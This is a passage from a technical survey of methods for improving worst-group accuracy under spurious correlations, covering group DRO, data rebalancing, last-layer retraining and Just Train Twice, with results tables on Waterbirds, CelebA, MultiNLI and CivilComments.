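This also explains how the criterion can work without group labels. A class's accuracy is the weighted mean of its groups' accuracies. Blond men are only about 6% of the blond class in CelebA, so its accuracy mostly measures blond women. But a checkpoint that predicts "blond" more readily gets more blond women and more blond men right, so the common group's accuracy can stand in for the rare group's. Toxic comments that mention different identities are probably linked in the same way. On Waterbirds, the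 link is more direct because the balanced validation set gives waterbirds on land half the weight in their class, compared with 5% in a validation set with the training proportions.

The criterion should fail when checkpoints differ mainly in how much they rely on the spurious attribute. If a CelebA network came to rely more on gender, its accuracy might rise by 2 points on blond women and fall by 20 on blond men. Its accuracy on the blond class as a whole would still rise by about 0.7 points.

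Selecting checkpoints by worst-class accuracy can also favour the class that doesn't contain the worst group. Le and colleagues' CelebA network had an accuracy of about 88% on the non-blond class and 96% on the blond class, calculated from its group accuracies, but its worst group was blond men, at 50.2%. Choosing a checkpoint that predicted "non-blond" more often would raise worst-class accuracy and probably lower the accuracy for blond men.

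CXRMultisite has very few images in its rare class. If the smallest group makes up the same share of the validation set as of the training set, it has only about 34 validation images. Even a criterion that used group labels would be noisy on this dataset.

For ERM alone, choosing a better stopping point improves worst-group accuracy by a limited amount. Sagawa and colleagues searched over penalty strengths and epochs and kept the ERM model with the best worst-group validation accuracy. The selected models' worst-group accuracy was 63.7% on Waterbirds, 47.8% on CelebA and 66.4% on MultiNLI, which is 3.7, 6.7 and 0.7 points higher than after training to convergence. None of these gains is more than about two standard errors of the selected model's score. The losses in SubpopBench are larger partly because they are pooled across many training methods, some of which are far more sensitive to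 the stopping time. With group DRO, for example, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 88.3% after one epoch and 41.1% after fifty.

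## Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group DRO can raise worst-group accuracy by tens of percentage points, but it usually lowers average accuracy. In the tuned Waterbirds comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO scored 93.5% on average and 91.4% in the worst group, while ERM scored 97.0% and 63.7%. The gain in worst-group accuracy depends on how strongly the training is regularised and how well the ERM model is tuned.

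### The objective and one update

Where ERM minimises the average loss, group DRO minimises the highest of the group losses:

$$
\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\bigl[\ell(\theta; x, y)\bigr],
$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. In training, $L_g$ is the average loss over the group's training examples. A model with a low maximum has a low loss on every mixture of the groups. Other forms of distributionally robust optimisation guard against every distribution within some distance of the training data. Some of those distributions are implausible, and guarding against them can make a model too pessimistic. Group DRO avoids this by considering only mixtures of known groups, but it needs a group label for every training example. The trained model does not need group labels to make predictions.

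Computing every group's loss before each update would be slow on a large dataset. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights adding up to one, and repeat four steps:

1. Draw a group $g$, with equal probability for each group, and then an example from it.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the model's loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a step size.
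3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Change the parameters by $-\eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla\ell$, an ordinary gradient step scaled by the group's weight.

Suppose there are two groups with equal weights, $\eta_q = 0.1$, and the algorithm draws a minority example with a loss of 2.0.

| | Majority weight | Minority weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| After multiplying by $e^{0.1 \times 2.0} = 1.221$ | 0.500 | 0.611 |
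| After dividing by the sum, 1.111 | 0.450 | 0.550 |

The gradient step is then 0.55 times its usual size. If $\eta_\theta = 0.01$ and the loss has a slope of −3 in some parameter, that parameter rises by 0.0165.

One draw changes the weights only a little, but the changes accumulate. If the two weights start equal, the logarithm of their ratio is $\eta_q$ times the difference between the groups' total losses so far. If the loss stayed at 2.0 on minority examples and 0.1 on majority examples, the minority group's weight would reach 98% after 20 draws from each group. The weights settle only when the groups' losses become equal or approach zero.

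*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a simpler version that finds the group with the highest loss and trains only on its examples. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the worst group at each step, was unstable in some settings, so theirs adjusts the group weights gradually. Their algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

For convex losses and $m$ groups, the average of the original method's parameters over $T$ steps provably comes within an error proportional to $m\sqrt{\log m / T}$ of the best worst-group loss. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, improve this bound by a factor of about $\sqrt{m}$, mainly by drawing groups in proportion to their weights. They also prove that no algorithm can beat their best rate by more than a constant factor. *Stochastic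 Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) draws one example from every group at each step and needs about $m$ times fewer examples than the original method. These savings are modest with four groups. None of the guarantees covers neural networks, because their losses are not convex.

### Why the weights lose their effect

Neither objective distinguishes between networks that fit every training example, even if their worst-group test accuracies differ widely.

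Training might still lead the two methods to different networks. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, show that in simple cases it does not. Take a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. With weight $q_i$ on example $i$, each update is

$$
\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_i q_i\,(\theta^\top x_i - y_i)\,x_i .
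$$

Every update is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the parameters can move only within the span of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point in that span fits all the labels. The weights affect how quickly training reaches that point, but any run that fits all the data ends there.

For the logistic loss, used in classification, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier. This direction does not depend on the example weights either, as long as each weight converges to a positive value. Zhai and colleagues illustrated the squared-loss result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, where ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same linear model.

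For squared loss, they extend the result to very wide networks. Real networks may behave differently, as the Waterbirds results suggest. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds with standard settings until they fitted the data, worst-group accuracy was 76.9% with group DRO and 60.0% with ERM. They describe the two methods as performing similarly under these conditions, which is true of CelebA and MultiNLI but not of Waterbirds. Test-set sampling cannot explain the 17-point gap, though differences between training runs might explain part of it.

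### Strong penalties and early stopping

Group DRO has more effect when the network can't fit every training example. Sagawa and colleagues tried to prevent such a fit by raising the $\ell_2$ penalty, which adds $\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$ to the loss and so discourages large weights, from the usual $\lambda = 0.0001$ to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. In separate runs, they instead stopped training early, after one epoch on the image benchmarks and three on MultiNLI. The table gives average and worst-group test accuracy.

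| Benchmark | Training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard, 300 epochs | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% |
| | Strong penalty | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% |
| | One epoch | 93.8% / 6.7% | 93.2% / 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard, 50 epochs | 94.8% / 41.1% | 94.7% / 41.1% |
| | Strong penalty | 95.8% / 37.8% | 93.5% / 86.7% |
| | One epoch | 94.6% / 25.0% | 91.8% / 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard, 20 epochs | 82.5% / 65.7% | 82.0% / 66.4% |
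| | Three epochs | 82.8% / 66.0% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

A strong penalty prevents a network from fitting every training example, and the training objective determines which ones it fits. On Waterbirds, worst-group training accuracy fell to 35.7% with ERM but stayed at 97.5% with group DRO. The 56 waterbirds on land receive 1.2% of the weight in ERM's loss, so fitting them may reduce the loss by less than it adds to the penalty. Group DRO raises their weight until fitting them reduces the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. The penalty also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so much of the improvement also appears on new images.

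With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, group DRO has higher average and worst-group accuracy than ERM. But ERM with the standard penalty has a higher average accuracy (97.3%) than either model, so the gain in worst-group accuracy still comes with some loss of average accuracy. The same $\lambda$ also restrains ERM more, because the average loss is at most as large as the highest group loss and so counts for less against an equal penalty. Group DRO even had the higher average training accuracy, 99.1% against 97.6%.

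According to the theory of Zhai and colleagues, a small penalty would not have been enough. They prove for very wide networks and squared loss that if training still brings the loss below $\epsilon$, the network's outputs differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most an amount of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The penalty therefore has to make the fit to the training data noticeably worse before reweighting can matter. On MultiNLI, however, Sagawa and colleagues tried seven penalties from 0.01 to 10, and none improved BERT's worst-group accuracy; only early stopping helped.

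### Adjusting for small groups

Even with a strong penalty, small groups generalise worse than large ones. In the group DRO model for Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Equal training losses would therefore leave unequal test losses. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues add their estimate of each group's generalisation gap to its training loss:

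$$
\min_\theta\ \max_g \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\},
$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and validation accuracy determines $C$. On Waterbirds the best value was $C = 2$, which adds 0.267 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.034 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training now treats the two groups as equally bad when the loss on waterbirds on land is 0.233 lower. The same adjustment would do nothing in ERM, because it would add a constant to the average.

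The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. At $C = 4$ it overcorrected, improving performance on the small groups but reducing it on the large ones.

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8%. If blond men were the worst group both times, the number classified correctly rose from 156 to 158 out of 180, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The formula also predicts a smaller effect on CelebA, which has 1,387 blond men in training, so at $C = 2$ their adjustment would exceed that of the largest group by only 0.046. *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) tuned $C$ only on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, and set it to zero elsewhere because tuning it had not brought large improvements on many datasets.

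### What the gain costs in average accuracy

For their final comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned group DRO and upweighting by worst-group validation accuracy, like the ERM models in the previous section. Upweighting gives every group equal total weight, here by drawing examples from each group equally often. They could also tune $C$ for group DRO, but only at one penalty strength. The table gives average and worst-group accuracy, with the standard error of the worst-group score in brackets.

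| Benchmark | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% (1.9) | 95.1% / 88.0% (1.3) | 93.5% / 91.4% (1.1) |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% (3.7) | 92.9% / 83.3% (2.8) | 92.9% / 88.9% (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% (1.6) | 81.2% / 64.8% (1.6) | 81.4% / 77.7% (1.4) |

On Waterbirds, switching from ERM to group DRO lowers average accuracy by 3.5 points and raises worst-group accuracy by 27.7 points, a gain of about 8 points for each point lost. The ratio is also about 8 on MultiNLI (11.3 points gained, 1.4 lost), but about 21 on CelebA (41.1 gained, 2.0 lost).

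On Waterbirds, upweighting raises worst-group accuracy by 24.3 points and lowers average accuracy by 1.9. Moving from upweighting to group DRO adds only 3.4 points of worst-group accuracy and lowers average accuracy by another 1.6, a larger loss for each point gained. The 3.4-point gain is about two standard errors. On CelebA, group DRO's worst-group accuracy is 5.6 points higher than upweighting's, a difference of about one and a half standard errors.

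The drop in average accuracy also depends on how the groups are weighted. On Waterbirds, switching from ERM to group DRO lowers the training-weighted average by 3.5 points but raises group-balanced accuracy, which weights the four groups equally. ERM's group-balanced accuracy can be at most 90.9%, because its accuracy on one group is 63.7%. Group DRO's must be at least 91.4%, its worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, the same reasoning gives at most 87.0% for ERM and at least 88.9% for group DRO.

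Across the 78 ERM models that Izmailov and colleagues plotted for Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by 8.3 points for each point of average accuracy gained. Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy by a similar amount for each point of average accuracy lost. By the standard of Miller and colleagues, a model so far above the ERM trend has gained real robustness, but a developer who chose models by their training-weighted average accuracy would reject it.

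### Fixed weights and the MultiNLI result

Upweighting was the only method in the comparison with lower worst-group accuracy than ERM, at 64.8% against 66.4% on MultiNLI, a difference within sampling error. But its average accuracy was 1.6 points below ERM's and its worst-group accuracy was 12.9 points below group DRO's, and both of these differences are far too large to be due to chance.

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that upweighting overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. The group sizes make this plausible. If an epoch still draws 206,175 examples, three epochs of equal sampling use each of the 1,521 entailments with negation about 68 times on average, but each example in the largest group only 1.5 times. Upweighting keeps the rare group's weight fixed even after the network has fitted it, whereas group DRO shifts weight towards groups with higher loss.

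Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex, there are always fixed weights for which the group DRO solution also minimises the weighted loss, though finding them is as hard as solving the original problem. Without convexity, such weights may not exist. Their counterexample has two data points, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a single parameter. The losses below are a simple choice with the same worst-case values as theirs.

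| | $\theta_1$ | $\theta^*$ | $\theta_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on $z_1$ | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Loss on $z_2$ | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Higher of the two | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

Group DRO selects $\theta^*$. For any weights that sum to one, the weighted loss at $\theta^*$ is 0.6. The weighted loss at $\theta_1$ equals the weight on $z_2$, and at $\theta_2$ it equals the weight on $z_1$. At least one of these weights is at most 0.5, so weighted training always selects $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$, both of which have a worst-case loss of 1.

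The counterexample proves that on some problems, every choice of fixed weights fails. It does not show that MultiNLI is one of those problems. The comparison on MultiNLI included only weights inversely proportional to group size.

### CivilComments

Koh and colleagues tested group DRO on CivilComments with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The benchmark's sixteen groups overlap, but group DRO needs groups that do not, so they divided the training data in simpler ways. One division used the two classes, toxic and non-toxic. Another used four groups, defined by class and by whether the comment mentions Black people. The results are means over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

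| Training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.2% | 56.0% (3.6) |
| Reweighting, two classes | 89.8% | 69.2% (0.9) |
| Group DRO, two classes | 90.2% | 69.1% (1.8) |
| Reweighting, four groups | 89.2% | 66.2% (1.2) |
| Group DRO, four groups | 89.9% | 70.0% (2.0) |

Balancing the classes accounts for almost the whole gain. Group DRO with four groups beat class reweighting by only 0.8 points, less than its own standard deviation. Accuracy improved slightly on comments that mention Black people, but it fell for some other groups, such as non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people. Using all 512 combinations of class and identities as groups also made little difference.

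The four-group model gains about 6 points of worst-group accuracy for each point of average accuracy it loses. Lowering the threshold in the hypothetical toxicity classifier gained about 5. Much of the improvement on CivilComments could therefore come from labelling more comments toxic rather than from recognising toxicity better.

### How well the gains hold up

Better tuning of ERM removes much of group DRO's advantage on the image benchmarks. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each benchmark and ran each combination five times. They chose the settings and the stopping epoch by worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy and compares group DRO's lead over ERM with its lead in the earlier studies. Group reweighting is the equivalent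 of upweighting.

| Benchmark | ERM | Group reweighting | Group DRO | Lead over ERM | Earlier lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 87.1% | 1.6 | 27.7 |
| CelebA | 79.7% | 84.3% | 86.9% | 7.2 | 41.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 69.6% | 78.0% | 10.4 | 11.3 |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 72.0% | 69.9% | 8.6 | 14.0 |

On Waterbirds, the remaining lead is smaller than the 3.4-point standard deviation of group DRO's score. Most of the change comes from ERM, which rose from 63.7% to 85.5%. The wider search included learning rates and batch sizes, which Sagawa and colleagues had not varied freely. The 8-to-1 exchange rate is therefore specific to one pair of tuned models. A better ERM model would give a different rate, but Idrissi and colleagues do not report the average accuracies needed to calculate it.

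Group DRO's lead on MultiNLI hardly changed, and this is the only benchmark on which it differed significantly from the other methods that train with group labels. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that this is because negation words in the dataset help a classifier in only a small proportion of cases. Reweighting also no longer falls below ERM on MultiNLI, so its earlier failure seems partly due to the settings used.

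Group labels in the validation set mattered more than the choice between group DRO and ERM. With settings chosen by worst-group validation accuracy, group DRO's worst-group accuracy averaged 80.5% over the four benchmarks, 7.0 points above ERM's 73.5%. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, group DRO lost 14.9 points and fell below the ERM models selected by worst-group accuracy.

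Group DRO's gains are less reliable outside these benchmarks. It did not beat ERM on any of the other nine WILDS datasets. On FMoW-WILDS, for example, its accuracy in the worst world region was 30.8%, compared with 32.3% for ERM. Most of those datasets test models on hospitals, cameras or places absent from training, and balancing the groups in the training data does not necessarily help with new ones. Yang and colleagues found that current methods improve worst-group accuracy where a dataset has spurious correlations or imbalanced classes, but not where an attribute is merely rare or missing from the training data.

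Group DRO also requires someone to identify and label the spurious attribute. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that such labels often do not exist in practice. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds that groups become even smaller when there are several spurious attributes, and a few examples represent a group poorly however heavily they are weighted.

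Sagawa and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem on CelebA. They replaced the gender label with a related label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. With these groups, group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the gender labels and 37.8% for ERM with the same penalty.

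## Rebalancing, last-layer retraining and methods without group labels

Several methods simpler than group DRO come close to its worst-group accuracy. A developer can balance the data before training, refit only the last layer of a trained ERM network, or use a network's early mistakes in place of group labels.

### Balancing the data before training

Subsampling randomly removes examples from the larger groups until every group is the same size as the smallest. Upsampling keeps all the data but draws examples from small groups more often. On average, this has the same effect as upweighting, which gives the loss on each of those examples more weight. All three methods can also balance classes instead of groups, which requires no group labels in training.

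Subsampling by group discards all but 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, leaving 56 per group. It still had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of the seven methods that Idrissi and colleagues compared, including group DRO. The table gives the worst-group accuracies they reported; they did not report averages.

| Benchmark | Data left after group subsampling | ERM | Group subsampling | Class subsampling | Class upsampling |
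|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4.7% | 85.5% | 89.1% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| CelebA | 3.4% | 79.7% | 85.6% | 79.9% | 82.9% |
| MultiNLI | 4.4% | 67.6% | 68.9% | 64.9% | 68.0% |
| CivilComments | 18.9% | 61.3% | 71.8% | 51.2% | 67.5% |

Group subsampling averages 78.8% over the four benchmarks, compared with 80.5% for group DRO. The gap comes mainly from MultiNLI, where group DRO leads by 9.1 points. Group DRO also leads by 1.3 points on CelebA, but group subsampling is ahead on Waterbirds and CivilComments. An epoch takes about 5 minutes with group subsampling, compared with 39 with group DRO.

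Group subsampling also depends less on regularisation than group DRO or group upsampling. When Idrissi and colleagues ruled out early stopping and strong weight penalties, group subsampling lost 1.5 points, group DRO 10.3 and group upsampling 12.0. This is consistent with the theory of Zhai and colleagues, in which example weights stop mattering once a network fits all its training data. Subsampling changes which data the network has to fit, so its effect remains even then.

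Less data can even give a better decision boundary. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing lowers the worst-group error of a max-margin classifier when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. A simplified case in one dimension illustrates the reason. Suppose a single feature separates two groups with different labels, and exponential noise with mean $b$ pushes examples towards the boundary. The furthest of $n$ examples travels about $b(\ln n + 0.58)$ on average. A max-margin classifier puts its threshold halfway between the furthest examples of the two groups, so the threshold shifts towards the smaller group by about

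$$
\frac{b}{2}\,\ln\frac{n_{\text{large}}}{n_{\text{small}}}.
$$

With 3,498 landbirds on land and 56 waterbirds on land, the shift is about $2.1b$. With equal numbers it is zero on average.

The best evidence for the effect on average accuracy is still the upweighting baseline of Sagawa and colleagues, which had a training-weighted average accuracy of 95.1% and a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds.

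### Why class balancing can collapse late in training

Class balancing needs only class labels, which are always available, but its benefit can disappear during long training. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a recent convolutional network on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments, until training loss was near zero, without early stopping. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell sharply during training with both class upsampling and class upweighting, and ended no higher than without balancing. Class balancing makes no difference on MultiNLI, whose classes are already balanced.

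They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the minority group within the rare class. CelebA has 5.7 times as many non-blond faces as blond ones. If each epoch draws as many images as the training set contains, 20 epochs of class-balanced sampling show the network each blond face about 67 times and each non-blond face about 12 times. Blond men remain only 6% of the blond faces, so gender is as good a cue within the class as before, but the repetition makes the 1,387 blond men easier to memorise. They did not test this explanation directly, but well-timed early stopping seems to prevent the collapse, as it should if overfitting is the cause.

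Class subsampling avoids the repetition, but whether it helps depends on which class contains the small groups. On CelebA it discards only non-blond faces, so every blond man stays and their share of the data rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. On Waterbirds the larger class, landbirds, also contains a small group, the 184 landbirds on water. Cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of that group, and worst-group accuracy falls.

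Idrissi and colleagues gave almost the opposite advice. They recommended against class subsampling, which scored ten points below ERM on CivilComments, and got good results with class upsampling. Much of the disagreement probably comes from tuning. Idrissi and colleagues used group labels to choose both the settings and the stopping epoch, so they could stop an upsampled run before it collapsed. A developer without group labels is closer to the situation LaBonte and colleagues studied.

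LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise that discards part of the larger class and then upsamples the smaller one. Discarding down to a two-to-one class ratio leaves 2,226 landbirds in Waterbirds, about 111 of them on water. This mixture reached 81.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and a three-to-one mixture reached 77.6% on the four-group version of CivilComments. Both beat pure subsampling, upsampling and upweighting. On CelebA, subsampling was best, at 74.1%. Choosing among the schemes by worst-class accuracy led to the same choices as using worst-group accuracy. The paper does not give average test accuracies for these models.

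Even when classes are balanced, the network's features differ between groups. LaBonte and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of each group's features at the input to the last layer. Its largest eigenvalue is the variance in the direction where those features vary most. Within each class, this variance was at least as large for the minority group as for the majority group, except in one run on CelebA. The class with the larger ratio of minority to majority variance usually also had the larger accuracy gap between groups. A wider spread would put more minority examples on the wrong side of a boundary, but the correlation does not show that the spread causes the errors.

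### Refitting only the last layer

The methods so far change how the whole network trains. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, instead take a finished ERM network and replace its final linear layer. Their method, deep feature reweighting, has four steps:

1. Train the network by ERM on the ordinary training set, without group labels.
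2. Discard the last layer, run the rest of the network over held-out data with group labels, and save the features.
3. Keep every example of the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others.
4. Fit a logistic regression to these features, repeat with ten random subsets, and average the weights.

The validation set usually supplies the held-out data. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images each, so each fit uses 532 images, 133 from each group, to set weights on 2,048 features. An $\ell_1$ penalty, which drives many weights to exactly zero, keeps the fit from using irrelevant features. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 87.7% to 92.9%. On CelebA each fit uses 728 faces, 182 from each group. Finding the 182 blond men requires labelling the gender of all 3,056 blond faces in the validation set.

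The next table gives average and worst-group accuracy, each as a mean over five runs. Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the sixteen overlapping groups.

| Benchmark | ERM | Last layer refitted on validation data | Last layer refitted on training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1% / 74.9% | 94.2% / 92.9% | 97.0% / 90.2% |
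| CelebA | 95.3% / 46.9% | 91.3% / 88.3% | 90.6% / 80.7% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 65.9% | 82.1% / 74.7% | 82.5% / 71.5% |
| CivilComments | 92.1% / 55.6% | 87.2% / 70.1% | 92.0% / 58.0% |

Refitting the last layer on validation data gives results close to those of group DRO, without needing group labels for the training set. The quality of the original classifier matters little. One Waterbirds network trained with a stronger weight penalty had a worst-group accuracy of 24.1%, and refitting its last layer raised that to 88.0%.

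Refitting on training data works less well because the network has partly memorised the minority images, so their features differ from those of new images in the same groups. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by removing minority examples before training the network and bringing them back only to refit the last layer. On CelebA, a network trained without blond men had 21.7% worst-group accuracy before the refit and 89.0% after it. When the training data included blond men, refitting gave 80.7%.

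### What the refit reveals about ERM features

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that ERM networks learn the core features well and mainly give too much weight to the spurious ones. In the two-feature toy model, refitting the last layer changes $r$, the relative weight of the spurious feature, but not the noise $\sigma$. If the refit brings every network to about the same $r$, the model predicts a straight line on probit axes. This would help explain why Izmailov and colleagues' points fell much closer to a line after last-layer retraining.

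A test with the backgrounds removed supports the conclusion. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations and tested them on the usual images and on birds against plain grey.

| Training images with matching background | Worst group, usual images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

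Even a network trained only on birds against matching backgrounds recognised the birds when the background was removed. Its score for a class was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The last layer therefore seems to add two nearly independent signals, and changing its weights should help most when this is the case.

The bird features may have come from ImageNet pretraining, though, because the networks started from ImageNet weights. A last layer fitted to ImageNet features, without first training the network on Waterbirds, already reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy, only 4.2 points below the full method. Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence about what ERM learns from data with a spurious correlation. CelebA is better evidence, since the same procedure reached only 73.1% there, 15.2 points below the full method.

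The limits of last-layer retraining are clearer in experiments with networks trained from scratch. Kirichenko and colleagues stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a harder image, whose class was the label. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a network with a refitted last layer could classify the harder half almost as accurately as a network trained on that half alone. When the digit always matched, refitting did not achieve this for photographs of cars and trucks.

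High scores in such tests can also mislead, because a refitted last layer can find useful information in features that the network learned for another task. As a control, the researchers trained a network only to tell 0s from 1s, then refitted its last layer to recognise the harder half. It reached 92.5% on other digits and 92.1% on clothing, although its earlier layers had never trained on either, but only 61.4% on cars and trucks.

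In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) also applied the method to medical data. They conclude that it can raise worst-group accuracy but that the refitted classifier remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Refitting can balance only labelled attributes, and Yang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that reducing reliance on one spurious attribute can increase reliance on another.

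### Just Train Twice and later methods

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues introduced in 2021, tries to find minority examples without group labels. It first trains a network by ERM for a small number $T$ of epochs. This network should rely mostly on the spurious attribute, so the training examples it misclassifies should come largely from the minority groups. JTT then trains a second network from scratch on a dataset in which each misclassified example appears $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times.

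The table works through an invented case on Waterbirds with $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 50$.

| Group | Training images | First network's mistakes | Images in second training set | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 20 | 4,478 | 73.0% | 35.4% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 60 | 3,124 | 3.8% | 24.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 45 | 2,261 | 1.2% | 17.9% |
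| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 35 | 2,772 | 22.0% | 21.9% |

The second training set is far more balanced, although a third of the mistakes came from the majority groups. The method is sensitive to the choice of $T$, because a network that trains long enough makes no mistakes on its training set, which leaves no examples to upweight.

Imbalanced classes cause a further difficulty for JTT. If the first network missed 80% of CelebA's blond men and 20% of its blond women, women would still make up four fifths of the blond mistakes because they are so much more numerous. JTT would then mostly upweight the rare class. LaBonte and colleagues also note that JTT relies on worst-group accuracy rising during training, but that accuracy collapses under class upsampling on CelebA and CivilComments.

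Kirichenko and colleagues list published results for JTT and two related methods. Correct-n-Contrast finds likely minority examples much as JTT does, then trains a second network to give examples of the same class similar features regardless of their spurious attribute. Spread Spurious Attribute uses the group-labelled validation set to predict group labels for the training data. The pairs below are training-weighted average accuracy and worst-group accuracy.

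| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 93.3% / 86.7% | 88.0% / 81.1% | 78.6% / 72.6% | 91.1% / 69.3% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 90.9% / 88.5% | 89.9% / 88.8% | – | 81.7% / 68.9% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | 92.2% / 89.0% | 92.8% / 89.8% | 79.9% / 76.6% | 88.2% / 69.9% |

JTT has a smaller advantage over ERM when ERM is well tuned. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 85.6% on Waterbirds, 75.6% on CelebA, 67.5% on MultiNLI and 67.8% on CivilComments. It clearly beat ERM only on CivilComments, by 6.5 points. Class upsampling is simpler and takes about half as long per epoch, and its worst-group accuracy averaged 2.1 points higher than JTT's over the four benchmarks.

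Automatic feature reweighting, by Shikai Qiu and colleagues (2023), refits the last layer on a random held-out part of the training set, with more weight on high-loss examples, so it does not need a group-balanced set. *FairDropout* (2025) steers the memorisation of minority examples into certain neurons during training and switches those neurons off at test time.

### How much these methods rely on labelled validation data

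JTT has two settings that ERM lacks, $T$ and $\lambda_{\text{up}}$, and researchers normally tune them by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. The table gives the worst-group test accuracies that Idrissi and colleagues reported, averaged over the four benchmarks, for models chosen by worst-group validation accuracy and for models chosen by average validation accuracy.

| Method | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by average |
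|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Class upsampling | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Class subsampling | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Group upsampling | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 68.4% |

Without the labelled validation set, JTT falls below ERM, so its small lead in the first column depends on group labels even though its training uses none. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that people with such labels should use them to fit part of the model, as last-layer retraining does, and not only to tune settings. Their results make this persuasive when the validation set is large enough for both purposes.

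But average accuracy is a poor selection criterion, so this comparison may be too harsh on methods without group labels. For SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues instead used worst-class accuracy when neither the training nor the validation data had group labels. In this setting, methods that normally balance groups balance classes instead. The table gives worst-group accuracies averaged over three runs, and the last column gives the mean over all 12 datasets. Classifier retraining refits the last layer on class-balanced samples of the training set. Like the later JTT, Learning from Failure uses one network to find hard examples for another.

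| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 66.4% | 59.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2% | 48.3% | 51.0% | 65.1% | 60.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 75.0% | 53.0% | 42.2% | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| Class resampling | 70.0% | 74.1% | 61.0% | 66.8% | 64.3% |
| Classifier retraining | 76.3% | 69.6% | 67.8% | 65.4% | 66.1% |
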